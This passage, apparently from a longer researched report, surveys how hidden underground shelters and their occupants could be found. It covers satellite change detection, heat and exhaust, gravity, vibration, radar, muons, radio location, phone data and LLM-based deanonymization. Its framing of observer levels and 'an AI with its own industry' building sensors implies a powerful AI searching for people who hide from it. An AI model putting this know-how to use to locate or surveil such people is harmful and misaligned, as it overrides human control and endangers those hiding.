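Comparing raw pictures from two dates gives poor results because the sun is lower in winter, crops ripen, clouds cast shadows, and two satellites record slightly different colours for the same field. Newer systems first reduce the image of each place to a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, which should stay similar when only the lighting or the sensor changes. The process has four steps.

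1. **Align the images.** Software places every image on the same grid and corrects for hills and viewing angle. An error of half a pixel would make every roof edge and riverbank look like a change.
2. **Turn each place into an embedding.** A neural network takes in all the measurements of one square of ground over a period and produces the list of numbers. No single number means "road" or "soil", but places with similar surfaces get similar lists.
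3. **Compare dates.** The software measures the angle between the old list and the new one for the same square. A small angle means little change.
4. **Rank the anomalies.** The squares with the largest changes go to the top of a list. A good ranking also allows for what is normal nearby, since a large change is routine on farmland and odd on a rocky slope. Sharper images, other records or people then have to settle what happened.

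The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations. It combines optical, radar, lidar and climate data into an embedding of 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, *AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) reports more than 1.4 trillion embeddings a year and mentions observing new construction as a use. At 64 bytes each, one year of embeddings for the whole planet takes up about 90 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

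The comparison in step 3 is simple arithmetic. Every embedding has length 1, so, as Google explains in its guide to the data, the cosine of the angle between two of them is their dot product:

cos θ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄,

where a is the embedding for one year and b for another. The result is 1 if the two are identical and falls as they diverge. One graphics card could do the multiplication for the entire planet in seconds, although loading the data would take much longer.

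AlphaEarth's change detection is useful but far from reliable. Brown and colleagues tested it on places in the United States, using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on changed and unchanged places, so guessing scores 50%. With a few hundred labelled examples, AlphaEarth scored 78% for changes in land cover (such as forest becoming bare soil) and 79% for changes in land use. When it had no examples of what counted as a change and just flagged large differences, it scored about 71% on both, and an older network trained on everyday photographs did slightly better on land use, at 73%. Searching for a hidden shelter is closer to the case without examples, and error rates like these would produce too many false alarms in a planet-wide search unless the threshold for flagging a change were much stricter.

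Google has since retrained the model on more data, which it says had no notable effect on the test scores, and the yearly embeddings now run from 2017 to 2025, as *Exploring the potential of AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings* (2026) notes. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) points out that an embedding of a whole year dilutes a sudden event among many unchanged days. A three-week excavation takes up only 6% of the year. In a more important change, Google now offers selected customers embeddings for periods as short as five days, according to its *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026). One of those customers, the mapping firm Woolpert, already combines them with newly ordered images at 50-centimetre resolution.

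The one-metre layer of spoil covers 150 of AlphaEarth's squares and the cone covers about 22, so both could show up. A one-metre vent covers less than 1% of one square and would almost certainly be lost in the square's average.

Building a system like this no longer requires a company of Google's size. The non-profit institute Ai2 released an open competitor in October 2026, and Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1.3* reports that the model scored highest on 20 of 27 tests against AlphaEarth and one other model. Its final training run would cost about $2,720 in rented computing. Ai2 also published maps of change around the illegal gold mines of La Pampa in Peru. The mining spread south-east between 2017 and 2020. By 2025 that area showed little change, and the largest changes were in the older western zone, where some were new digging and others were plants growing back. Both produce a high change score,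 so an analyst has to look at the images to tell them apart.

Satellites are also beginning to analyse their own images. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes YAM-9, a satellite that runs a small Google model. Operators can give it a new target by sending a plain-language request, such as to find a country's railway hubs, instead of new software. In ground tests it sorted 7,960 images into broad categories, such as beach or residential area, with 88.2% accuracy, but by July 2026 it had made only two live captures in orbit. Its developers think about 100 such satellites could cover the planet in real time. Onboard analysis matters most while a shelter is being built or resupplied, because a satellite that recognises a convoy immediately can alert another to follow the convoy.

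### Looking back

Builders can cover a road and plant trees over excavated earth, but they can't remove the pictures that satellites took while the site was bare. The first Landsat satellite was launched in 1972, and Google Earth Engine now holds more than thirty years of imagery and other data, over 80 petabytes, much of which anyone can search.

Once an analyst suspects a site, archived images also make it easy to date the change. If a hillside looks different in 2025 than it did in 2017, checking 2021 shows which half of the period contains the change, and two more checks narrow it to a single year. Software can then narrow it further. *WATCH* (2026) tested several models on dating changes at archaeological sites. The most accurate model picked the exact month 55% of the time, and the least accurate 15%. When an answer within three months counted as correct, the best score was 92.5%. Such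 a date is a strong cue because an observer can look up who was buying explosives or hiring trucks in the area during those months.

Old data can also reveal things that its collectors weren't looking for. According to The Debrief (2026), Luke Auld-Thomas, a doctoral student at Tulane University, was more than a dozen pages into a Google search when he found a lidar survey that a company had made for environmental monitoring. Northern Arizona University's *Have we found all the major Maya cities?* describes the survey as covering about 50 square miles of Campeche, Mexico. It contained an unreported Maya city. The data had been public, but nobody had examined it for ruins. A level-two observer could also examine data that private companies and armies have never published.

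### What the pictures can't settle

Overhead imagery is weakest where digging is normal or out of view. A large open-pit mine can move 25,000 tonnes of rock in less than a day, so the spoil from a reference shelter would not stand out from the mine's ordinary variation. Work that starts inside an existing tunnel, cellar or warehouse needs no new road or portal, and the rock can leave through a gate that trucks already use. However, mines and large buildings are on maps and in registers, so an observer able to inspect them one by one could look for shelters hidden there without searching the whole planet.

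*Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* separates physical change from legal status. An image can show that a building has appeared, but not whether it has a permit. Similarly, an image of a large basement under construction doesn't show what the basement is for. An observer with the plans could compare the planned volume of the hole with the volume of spoil. If the plans describe a hole of 3,000 cubic metres and the heap beside it contains 15,000, the plans don't account for all the spoil. This check fails if trucks remove the spoil as fast as it is dug, which is normal on city sites.

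Old shelters are the hardest to find with this kind of search. Planet's near-daily coverage began only in about 2017. Landsat's pictures from the 1970s had pixels roughly 80 metres across, so 1.5 hectares of spoil would have filled about two of them. Spy satellites took sharper pictures from the 1960s onwards, but only of places that interested their owners, and often months apart. There may be no picture of a bunker from those years being built, and forest or a car park may since have covered any traces the builders left. If people live in the bunker now, though, it must still release their heat and used air.

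## Heat, air and sensing through the ground

The reference shelter gives off 10 to 100 kilowatts of heat while people live in it. A large data centre can release a thousand times as much, so the shelter is a faint target for a thermal camera. How faint depends on whether the heat passes up through the rock or leaves in air or water.

### Heat through 20 metres of rock

Suppose the heat spreads evenly over one hectare and then rises through the rock above the roof. Once the flow has settled, the temperature difference across the rock is

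ΔT = QL/(kA).

- Q is the heat output in watts.
- L is the thickness of the rock, 20 metres.
- k is how well the rock conducts heat, here 2.5 watts per metre per kelvin, a typical value for hard rock. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.
- A is the area, 10,000 square metres.

A 100-kilowatt shelter would end up 80 kelvins warmer than the ground surface, and a 10-kilowatt shelter 8 kelvins warmer. If the surface averages 10 °C over the year, those shelters would reach 90 °C and 18 °C.

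Cold rock delays the heat's arrival at the surface because it absorbs heat for years before passing it on. The delay is usually estimated as the depth squared divided by the rock's diffusivity, which is about a millionth of a square metre per second. For a depth of 20 metres, that gives about 13 years. Some heat arrives sooner. At the end of a five-year stay, with similar rock above and below the shelter, about a quarter of its heat output would be emerging at the surface. By then, the rock beside a 100-kilowatt shelter would have warmed by about 28 kelvins, to 38 °C, which is dangerously hot in humid air. A shelter near the top of the range therefore has to send most of its heat out in air or water.

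Ground loses very roughly 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin it is warmer than its surroundings. Even after the heat has had time to reach the surface, the ground would be only about 1 kelvin warmer above a 100-kilowatt shelter and 0.1 kelvin warmer above a 10-kilowatt one. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites can distinguish about a tenth of a kelvin, in pixels 100 metres across, so they could detect a 1-kelvin difference against a uniform background. But damp soil, thin grass or a slope facing the afternoon sun can each shift the temperature of a hectare by several kelvins. Averaging many nights might reveal a steady excess of 1 kelvin, but probably not 0.1.

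An empty tunnel can also affect the temperature of the surface by interrupting the flow of the sun's heat into and out of the ground. *Enhancing Deep Cavity Detection Using Orthogonal Measurement Techniques*, by Howard, Wright and Howard, describes an American project that flew thermal cameras over a known tunnel in the Mojave Desert to look for this effect. The flights missed the times of greatest contrast and the sensors were noisier than expected, so the team could not measure the tunnel's thermal signature. Better timing would not help much with a tunnel 20 metres down, because the yearly cycle of warming and cooling fades by about two thirds for every 3 metres of rock, and less than 1% of it reaches that depth.

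### Vents, warm water and breath

Venting the heat concentrates it in a few places. If the air leaves 20 kelvins warmer than it came in, removing 100 kilowatts takes about 4 cubic metres of air a second. Through a round vent one metre across, that air flows constantly at about 5 metres per second. Thermal cameras barely detect the air itself, but they do detect the grille, rock and soil it warms.

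A warm patch has to fill a reasonable share of a pixel to show up. Suppose the vent is 20 kelvins warmer than the ground around it. It would raise the average temperature of a Landsat pixel by less than two thousandths of a kelvin, which is too little to detect. In a pixel 3.5 metres across, the resolution that the British company SatVu designs its satellites for, the rise would be about 1.3 kelvins. Such images are becoming easier to get. SatVu began selling images from one satellite in June 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026) and had another in orbit by December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). Hydrosat (2026) has announced a constellation meant to combine sharp thermal images with broad daily coverage. If it works as planned, an observer could get a thermal image of a remote valley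 without first needing a tip.

Water can carry the same heat in a much smaller flow. About 5 litres a second, warmed by 5 kelvins, would remove 100 kilowatts. If released into a small stream, that water could keep a stretch free of ice all winter. It would warm a river carrying 10 cubic metres a second by about two thousandths of a kelvin.

Even a shelter that could lose all its heat through the rock needs air. A hundred people exhale about 80 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, roughly as much as the soil under a hectare of woodland gives off in summer. To hold the gas at 0.5%, a common workplace limit, the shelter has to exchange about a tenth of a cubic metre of air every second, and the air it releases contains about twelve times as much carbon dioxide as outside air. Once a light breeze has spread the exhaust over a plume 10 metres wide and 5 metres high, the excess is about 5 parts per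 million, well within the normal swing between day and night. A sensor would need to be close to the vent to detect it. Satellites that map carbon dioxide can find power stations, but those emit thousands of tonnes a day.

Moisture is easier to see. The same hundred people lose about 100 litres of water a day through their breath and skin, and on a cold morning the exhaust can form a plume and leave frost on nearby plants. Where there is snow, even an ordinary camera can show the effects of heat. If a shelter gave off 10 kilowatts of heat and only a tenth of it went into the snow around the vent, it would melt about 260 kilograms a day, enough to clear more than two square metres of snow half a metre deep. Springs, septic tanks, caves and animal dens also make holes in snow, so each hole would still need checking.

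Warm exhaust also makes the view behind it shimmer. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) studied this for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*. They calculated that someone 3 kilometres from a vent could detect the shimmer through a lens 6 centimetres wide, given a backdrop several kilometres behind the vent. From above, the effect nearly disappears because the ground is only a few metres behind the warm air, so the method suits cameras on hilltops and is of little use from orbit.

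### Weighing the missing rock

An empty chamber weighs less than the rock that used to fill it, so gravity above it is slightly weaker. Unlike heat or radio waves, gravity passes through the ground undiminished by anything except distance. For a roughly round cavity the deficit is

Δg = GM/r²,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the missing mass and r is the distance to the cavity's centre. The reference shelter is missing 25,000 tonnes, and its centre is about 33 metres down. Directly above it the deficit is about 150 microgals, where one microgal is about a billionth of normal gravity. A flat, one-storey shelter of the same volume gives nearly the same result.

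| Position of the instrument | Shelter's signal (microgals) | Error of a tested instrument (microgals) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on the ground directly above | 150 | about 27 |
| Driving over it at 100 km/h | 150 | about 6,300 |
| In an aircraft, 300 m from the centre | 2 | 1,700–3,900 |
| In orbit, 400 km up | about 0.000001 | far too large |

In *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (2026), Shettell, Lee and colleagues describe a ground survey of 24 square kilometres of forest on an island near Singapore. They carried two spring gravimeters from point to point and checked them each night against a quantum gravimeter, which measures how fast a cloud of atoms falls. Gravity weakens with height, so a 10-centimetre error in a point's elevation shifts the reading by about 25 microgals. Tree cover blocked satellite positioning so badly that only 59 of their 262 points had elevations accurate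 to within 10 centimetres.

The survey took seven days, and its points were about 300 metres apart on average. The shelter's signal drops below 27 microgals about 50 metres to the side, so a survey like this could easily miss it. Gravity also varied naturally by 5,000 microgals across the island, more than thirty times the shelter's signal. Most of that variation is gradual, but a cave or a pocket of weathered rock can produce a dip as narrow as the shelter's.

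Moving instruments perform much worse, because every bump in the road or air registers as a change in gravity. The driving figure is from a road trial by Everitt, White and colleagues (2026), reported in *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying*. The same quantum gravimeter did far better on a ship, where repeated runs agreed to within 160 microgals. The aircraft figure, an error roughly a thousand times the shelter's signal, is from a flight campaign over Iceland described in *Advances in Portable Atom Interferometry-Based Gravity Sensing*.

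A gradiometer reduces the effect of shaking by comparing gravity at two heights at once. Stray, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography*, used one to survey an 8.5-metre line across a road above a known service tunnel. They detected the 2-metre-wide tunnel and located its centre horizontally to within about 20 centimetres, though its depth was much less certain. Their instrument reached an uncertainty of 20 eötvös, the unit for gravity gradients, in about ten minutes. The reference shelter would produce a signal of about 90 eötvös at ground level, so ten minutes in the right place would be enough to detect it.

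In *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) knew where to measure because they had noticed an underground entrance in a small wood behind their institute in China. An ordinary gravimeter found a dip in gravity of about 150 microgals, the same size as the reference shelter's, and they suspected a tunnel. A gradiometer in a minivan then showed two separate dips. When the building's managers let them in, they found a room beside a water tank, both with roofs about half a metre underground. They had also correctly estimated the depth of the water, at 1.8 metres. But a moderate breeze rocked the van enough to interrupt the measurements, and levelling the instrument took up to five minutes at each point.

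Gradiometers may eventually be able to detect shelters from the air. Happer and colleagues put the detection limits of small airborne and shipborne instruments at 0.5 to 1 eötvös. At 50 metres above the ground, the shelter would produce about 6 eötvös, but hills and changes in rock type can produce much larger readings, and the group rated the method's prospects as uncertain. Ordinary surveys are much more limited. The locations of hundreds of old British mine shafts, typically 2 metres wide, are unknown, and standard gravimeters can find them only within the top 3 or 4 metres of ground, according to *A portable magneto-optical trap with prospects for atom interferometry in civil engineering*.

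### Listening to the ground

Fans, pumps and generators shake the rock around them, and a geophone, a simple sensor pressed into the ground, can pick this up. Happer and colleagues estimated the speed of the ground's motion at a distance of R metres as

v ≈ 2.5 × (100/R) × √P micrometres per second,

where P is the power in watts that enters the ground as vibration. This leaves out absorption, which is slight over 100 metres of hard rock and severe in soil. A machine that puts one thousandth of a watt into the rock would move the ground 100 metres away at about 0.08 micrometres per second. If the machine hums at a steady frequency, an analyst can ignore all the others, and within a band one hertz wide even a noisy site moves at only about 0.01.

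Happer and colleagues thought a geophone would have to be within 20 to 60 metres of the source in soil, or 200 to 600 metres in rock, to record the highest useful frequencies clearly. Lower frequencies carry farther. Bouncing a laser off the ground from a distance would be far less sensitive than using a geophone because of turbulent air, and they judged it impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometre. Aiming the laser at an exhaust vent seemed more promising, because a vent vibrates much more than the ground. Electric motors also leak low-frequency magnetic fields, which soil hardly blocks. A good coil might detect these fields a kilometre away, unless interference from distant lightning drowned them out.

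Distributed acoustic sensing turns a fibre-optic cable into a long row of vibration detectors, and many places already have such cables in the ground. A device at one end sends laser pulses down the glass, and tiny flaws along the fibre scatter some of the light back. When the ground shakes, it stretches the fibre slightly and changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return gives the location. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) explains that the method works on unused telephone and internet cables, known as dark fibre, and can pick up traffic, construction and leaking pipes.

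In tests, underground optical fibres have picked up some of the sounds a shelter would make. In *Distributed Acoustic Fiber Sensing for Research Campuses and Large Scientific Infrastructures* (2025), a fibre in a particle accelerator's tunnel near Hamburg registered loudspeaker announcements in the tunnel, its air conditioning, and both axles of a bus crossing a manhole cover about 10 metres above. *Pressure Wave Detection and Localization in Deployed Underground Fiber* (2024) used a standard telecom fibre already in the ground to detect the 50-hertz hum of an office building's air conditioning and locate hammer blows near the cable.

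These are short distances. If a fan is detectable from 100 metres, a thousand kilometres of cable covers a strip of only 200 square kilometres. Cables mostly follow roads and railways and run through towns, where there is plenty of other machinery noise. A remote shelter may have no cable nearby. Each cable also needs a laser unit at one end, and a level-two observer would have only the units that people had already made.

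### Radar and muons

Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the ground from a cart and records the echoes. *Unsupervised detection of underground tunnels in ground-penetrating radar using depth-restricted reconstruction scoring* (Junaid, Khan and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attempt to detect tunnels that thieves dig to reach fuel pipelines, as a gang in Karachi had done. The researchers had no radar images of such tunnels, so three people dug one by hand on farmland in Islamabad. It was 0.6 metres wide and 1 metre high, and its roof was 0.9 to 1.4 metres below the surface.

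The team scanned the ground before the digging started and trained a neural network to compress and redraw those scans, so it became good at redrawing normal ground and bad at redrawing anything else. After the dig they scanned again, and the software flagged the places where the redrawn scan differed most from the real one at depths where a tunnel could be. Because the network doesn't need examples of tunnels, this method solves the problem of finding examples of the target, which the missile-site search avoided.

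The software flagged the tunnel on all 29 passes over it. It also flagged 1.9% of the test pictures of normal ground, or about 43 separate false alarms per kilometre, although the sample was only about 115 metres long. The false-alarm rate was 1.6% of pictures on a similar plot nearby and 9.3% on irrigated soil. Adjusting the threshold with some scans from the irrigated plot reduced its rate to 4.2%.

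All 29 passes crossed the same tunnel. The team dug two more, with roofs about 1.5 and 2 metres deep, and neither gave a clear echo. The reference shelter's roof is ten times as deep as the deeper of these. Lower radio frequencies go farther and can reach tens of metres in dry rock, but they produce a blurrier image, and wet clay still absorbs the signal within a few metres.

Satellite radar penetrates even less. At best, it has revealed old river channels under a metre or two of very dry Saharan sand. In March 2025, Italian researchers announced that satellite radar had shown enormous structures hundreds of metres below the Khafre pyramid at Giza. They said they had inferred the structures from tiny vibrations of the surface, so the radar waves did not need to travel that deep. Specialists in radar and in Egyptian archaeology rejected the claim. Many different arrangements of rock and empty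 space could produce the same faint vibrations. If the method did work, it would seriously threaten any shelter, because a level-two observer could apply it to archived radar images.

Muons can pass through much more rock. These particles rain down constantly from high in the atmosphere, and rock stops some of them, so an underground detector counts more muons from the direction of a cavity. For *Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography* (2023), Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues left photographic films in a Naples cellar 18 metres down for 28 days. The films showed what is probably an unknown burial chamber, 2 to 3.5 metres across and about 8.5 metres below the street. *Atmospheric muons as an imaging tool* (2019) describes a 26-day run elsewhere in the city, in a tunnel under about 40 metres of rock, that found another unknown cavity.

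A muon detector has to be in the right place because it images only what lies above it, as *Novel Muon Tomography Detector for the Pyramids* (Kouzes, Bonneville and colleagues, 2022) explains, though "above" includes well off to the side. *Discovery of a big void in Khufu's Pyramid* (2017) reports a void more than 30 metres long that detectors registered from 40 to 50 metres away, and one set of detectors was outside the pyramid. A detector can sit beside a pyramid or a steep hill, but under flat land it would have to go down a borehole deeper than the shelter, and an observer able to drill that hole could drill into the shelter instead. Muon imaging is also slow and can be unreliable. *First Demonstration of Underground Muon Imaging at an Archaeological Site* (Benhammou, Etzion and colleagues, 2025) describes ten days of imaging from a cistern in Jerusalem, which clearly showed an air shaft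 the team already knew about, using a detector that recorded fewer than one in five usable muons.

### Searching and confirming

The longest real test of these methods was the search for North Korean tunnels under the border with South Korea. From 1974, hundreds of South Korean and American personnel looked for them with drills, geophones, radio soundings and aerial photographs. According to Happer and colleagues, the searchers had found four by 1990, while defectors' accounts suggested that about a dozen were complete by the 1970s. The searchers found the four mainly through defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and used the drills and sensors mostly to locate tunnels they had already been told about. The North Koreans had masked the noise of blasting with artillery practice. Happer and colleagues concluded that structures more than about 30 metres down are very hard to find, even with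 years of access to the ground above.

Sensors have improved since then, and an occupied shelter gives off heat, noise and breath that an empty tunnel doesn't. Still, *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, an undated project page from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states that finding clandestine structures relies on "random tips and human intelligence". For level-one and level-two observers, thermal satellites are the only tool in this section that can search large areas, and they can find only exposed vents and warm water. The other tools confirm a site an observer already suspects.

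A level-three observer could turn some of these into search tools by building enough of them. The table gives rough estimates for all the world's land. The geophone rows assume a reach of 400 metres in rock and 40 metres in soil, and the gravity row assumes robots work day and night at the pace of the survey near Singapore.

| Method | How close the sensor must be | What a worldwide search would take |
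|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera on a drone | about 100 m above an open vent | a million drones for about a day |
| Geophones, if all land were rock | 200–600 m | 470 million sensors |
| Geophones, if all land were soil | 20–60 m | 47 billion sensors |
| Gravimeters | about 50 m | 31 billion readings, or 16 months for a million robots |
| Ground-penetrating radar | a few metres in most soils | impossible for a roof at 20 m in most ground |
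| Muon detectors | below the shelter or beside it | boreholes deeper than the shelter, everywhere |

The drone estimate uses the earlier calculation, which depended on a sweep width of 100 metres. That width is realistic for a warm vent in open country on a cold night, since a camera with 640 pixels across the strip would put about 30 of them on a one-metre vent. Under dense trees, or if the air comes out inside a barn, the width could still be close to zero. The geophone estimate is less plausible, but people already make over a billion phones a year, so an AI with its own industry could make half a billion simple sensors without much difficulty.

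Each of these searches would produce an enormous number of false alarms, but mostly different ones. A natural cave can match the shelter's gravity signal, and some caves release warm air in winter, but they don't hum at 50 hertz. A farmer's well pump hums but has no 10,000-cubic-metre hole beneath it. A level-three observer with all three kinds of reading for a hectare could dismiss most false alarms without digging.

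## Radio signals and the digital traces of people

Heat, vibration and weak gravity are side effects of a shelter that an observer has to separate from natural variation. A radio transmission is much easier to notice because it is meant to reach someone far away. Observers can also use records of the occupants, most of whom will have spent years carrying phones, driving past cameras and posting online before they went underground.

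### How receivers locate a transmitter

The oldest method is direction finding. A receiver compares the signal at several antennas to measure the direction it came from. Two receivers in different places give two lines on a map, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. If a measured direction is off by one degree, the line misses a transmitter 50 kilometres away by almost 900 metres.

Receivers can also compare arrival times. If the transmitter is r₁ from one receiver and r₂ from another, the signal reaches the second one later by

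Δt = (r₂ − r₁)/c,

where c is the speed of light. Many places share the same time difference, and together they form a curve on the map. Moving receivers provide a second curve, because each picks up a slightly different frequency, just as an ambulance siren sounds higher when it is approaching. The difference is

Δf = f(v₂ − v₁)/c,

where f is the transmitted frequency and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds at which the receivers are approaching the transmitter. The transmitter lies where the curves cross. If they cross twice, a third receiver shows which crossing is right.

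Suppose two satellites are flying 100 kilometres apart, one behind the other, at an altitude of 575 kilometres and a speed of 7.6 kilometres per second. A 400-megahertz transmitter lies directly under their path, 200 kilometres ahead of the midpoint between them. Ignoring the Earth's curvature, the transmitter is 594 kilometres from the leading satellite and 627 from the trailing one, so its signal reaches the trailing satellite 109 microseconds later. Because the trailing satellite is approaching the transmitter faster, it receives the signal at a frequency about 1,480 hertz higher. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond would shift the estimated position by about 200 metres.

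*Two-Dimensional Frequency-Difference-of-Arrival Varieties* (2024) notes that a signal that is poor for one of the two measurements is often good for the other. A long, steady tone has a precise frequency but no sharp feature to time, while a brief, wideband pulse is the opposite. *Comprehensive Review of Doppler Shift Localization Methods* (2026) lists the main limits on frequency measurements, including errors of a few hertz, transmitters that drift off frequency and poorly placed receivers.

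### What radio-mapping satellites pick up

Companies now sell the service of locating radio transmitters from orbit. The American firm HawkEye 360 has 30 satellites that work in clusters of three, and US government work brought in 61% of its revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *HawkEye 360 files to go public* (2026). SatNews (2023) reports that the satellites detect signals from 70 megahertz to 18 gigahertz, which includes walkie-talkies, satellite phones and ships' radars. Shortwave radio, which can cross an ocean by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, is below that range, but ground stations can find the direction it comes from. The satellites can collect almost nothing from messages sent through a buried cable or a narrow laser beam.

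Satellites can locate a radio transmitter even when its signals are brief and narrow-band. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *HawkEye 360 uses space-based RF to locate NOAA transmitter* describes an environmental sensor that had been sending data through an American weather satellite for years from an unknown location. It transmitted for 1.9 seconds at a time on a channel only 1.5 kilohertz wide, while other devices were also transmitting. HawkEye 360 located it, and the sensor's owner then used the position to find a second lost device.

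It helped that the searchers knew which channel to monitor and that the sensor transmitted repeatedly. Repetition makes a transmitter much easier to detect. Scientific American reports that HawkEye's satellites can revisit most places about once an hour. If they are in view for ten minutes of each hour, they have a one-in-six chance of receiving a single short burst. With twenty bursts at random times, the chance of receiving at least one is 97%. The observer still has to distinguish that burst from all the others, which is hard near a city and much easier in an empty valley.

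HawkEye's chief operating officer told the magazine that radio is something "you can't fully hide from". He has a commercial interest in that claim, and the magazine's main example was ships, which need radar to navigate safely. A shelter doesn't have to navigate, so it can avoid transmitting.

### Emissions nobody intended

Electronic devices emit some radio waves even with their transmitters off, because every processor runs on a clock signal and the wiring around it radiates that signal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this leakage in *SpyDir* to look for hidden cameras in rooms. Their handheld array located cameras to within 20 centimetres on average, but its range was only about 3.6 metres.

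Receivers also leak signals that can reveal them. *To See or Not to See* (2025) surveys three detectors of devices meant only to listen. One found microphones from 0.2 metres away, another found the simple receivers in doorbells from 26 metres, and the third found laptops from up to 30 metres by sending bait messages and watching for activity in the laptops' memory.

In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. A satellite 575 kilometres up is about 19,000 times as far away as the most distant laptop in that survey, so the leakage reaching it would be about 370 million times weaker. A search from orbit therefore could not find a shelter by the leakage from its ordinary electronics.

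Rock weakens signals further, and the loss depends heavily on how wet the rock is. The table shows roughly what share of a signal's power remains after absorption by 20 metres of rock, not counting the loss from distance.

| Frequency | Damp rock | Dry granite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz | 78% | 98% |
| 1 megahertz | 0.04% | 75% |
| 100 megahertz | less than a trillionth | 75% at best |

Damp rock would hide almost anything a laptop emits, but dry granite would hide much less. A cable or pipe running to the surface can also carry emissions past the rock.

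Unlike people in hiding, miners want their signals to get out. CDC's *Advanced Tutorial on Wireless Communication and Electronic Tracking* describes emergency mine systems that work between 100 hertz and 1 megahertz. The lowest of these frequencies pass through rock well, but near the antenna their fields fade with roughly the cube of the distance. A field that is easy to detect from 100 metres is a thousand times weaker at a kilometre, so the listener has to be almost overhead.

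A level-three observer could send listening drones close to the ground. At the speed used in the earlier examples, a million drones with a listening range of 30 metres would need about a day and a half to cover the world's land. They might detect a cable leaking radio signals at an entrance, but not a laptop under 20 metres of damp rock.

### From a person to a place

Phones produce the most thorough record of where people go. They report their position to the network even when nobody is using them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA's haul* (2013) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence agency, was collecting nearly five billion phone-location records a day. Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said the only way to hide your location was to "disconnect from our modern communication system and live in a cave". The NSA's CO-TRAVELER tools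 searched the records for people whose paths crossed those of a known target. An observer might use the same method to get from one suspected shelter builder to the rest.

Getting such data no longer takes a spy agency, because apps collect phone locations for advertisers and brokers resell them. In April 2026, US Central Command told Congress it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel in the Middle East, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The armed services have since said that they disable the advertising identifier on official phones. Location data from military sites was still on sale in September, and Wyden and Harrigan (2026) suggested that some or all of it might come from personal phones.

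Fitness apps have exposed places that were supposed to be secret. In 2018, a world map of workouts published by Strava revealed an unknown American base in Niger. DFRLab's *Data and Defense* explains that soldiers who couldn't leave a base tended to jog the same loop every day, which drew a bright circle or rectangle on an otherwise dark map. In a city like London, other people's workouts would have hidden the loop.

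In March 2026, a French naval officer ran 7 kilometres around the deck of the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle and posted the run publicly. According to the5krunner's *Strava* (2026), the newspaper Le Monde checked the position against a satellite picture taken 90 minutes later and found the carrier and its escorts. Such cueing takes almost no effort, and it worked even though the French navy presumably knew about the danger.

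Bans have not stopped people from revealing their location through fitness apps. *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 users logged workouts at American military sites in the Middle East, many of which Iran later attacked. At one base in Jordan, the runs clustered around the barracks, and an attack on the base's housing in July killed three soldiers. The base was no secret, so this doesn't prove Iran used the app. But it does show that some people will keep using an app after their employer forbids it and a war begins, and one such person in a shelter of a hundred could be enough to reveal its location.

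People who leave their phones at home can still leave traces when they pass cameras or buy fuel. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examined an app used by police in Xinjiang, where the state has detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system behind the app combines data on phone locations, identity cards, number plates and electricity use. Equipment at some checkpoints recognises faces and secretly records phones' identifying numbers. Drivers must swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and the system raises an alert if the buyer isn't the car's registered owner.

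Much of this was less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. According to Human Rights Watch, many of the alerts seemed to come from simple if-then rules, and officials had to check them in person, to the point of exhaustion. The system also seemed unable to detect when someone had merely moved to another part of China. A level-two observer would have every region's records and wouldn't get tired of checking them.

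### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Many people who would plan a shelter have probably discussed it online under a false name. Investigators could always identify some of them, but it took hours per person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it cheaply. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities, removed the names and links, and gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. Of the names it gave, 90% were right, and the search for each person cost $1 to $4.

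The researchers also built a faster system for matching large sets of profiles. One model extracts personal details from a user's posts, and a numerical search finds the most similar candidates. A stronger model then chooses among them, and a final step estimates confidence in that choice. With about 89,000 candidates and a threshold strict enough for 99% of matches to be right, the new system found 45% of the true matches in the main test, while a simpler method adapted from earlier research found 0.1%.

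Rare targets are less of a problem here than in the satellite search. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, the system could still find about 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers correct. This is because some people write things that hardly anyone else could have written. The results may overstate the danger to careful people, since the Hacker News users had never tried to hide.

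In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a web-searching agent 40 old search histories with no names attached, chosen because the same places, jobs or interests recurred in them. The agent identified ten of the people, and the researchers confirmed each identification with public evidence. In a separate test with invented records, one model named the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone.

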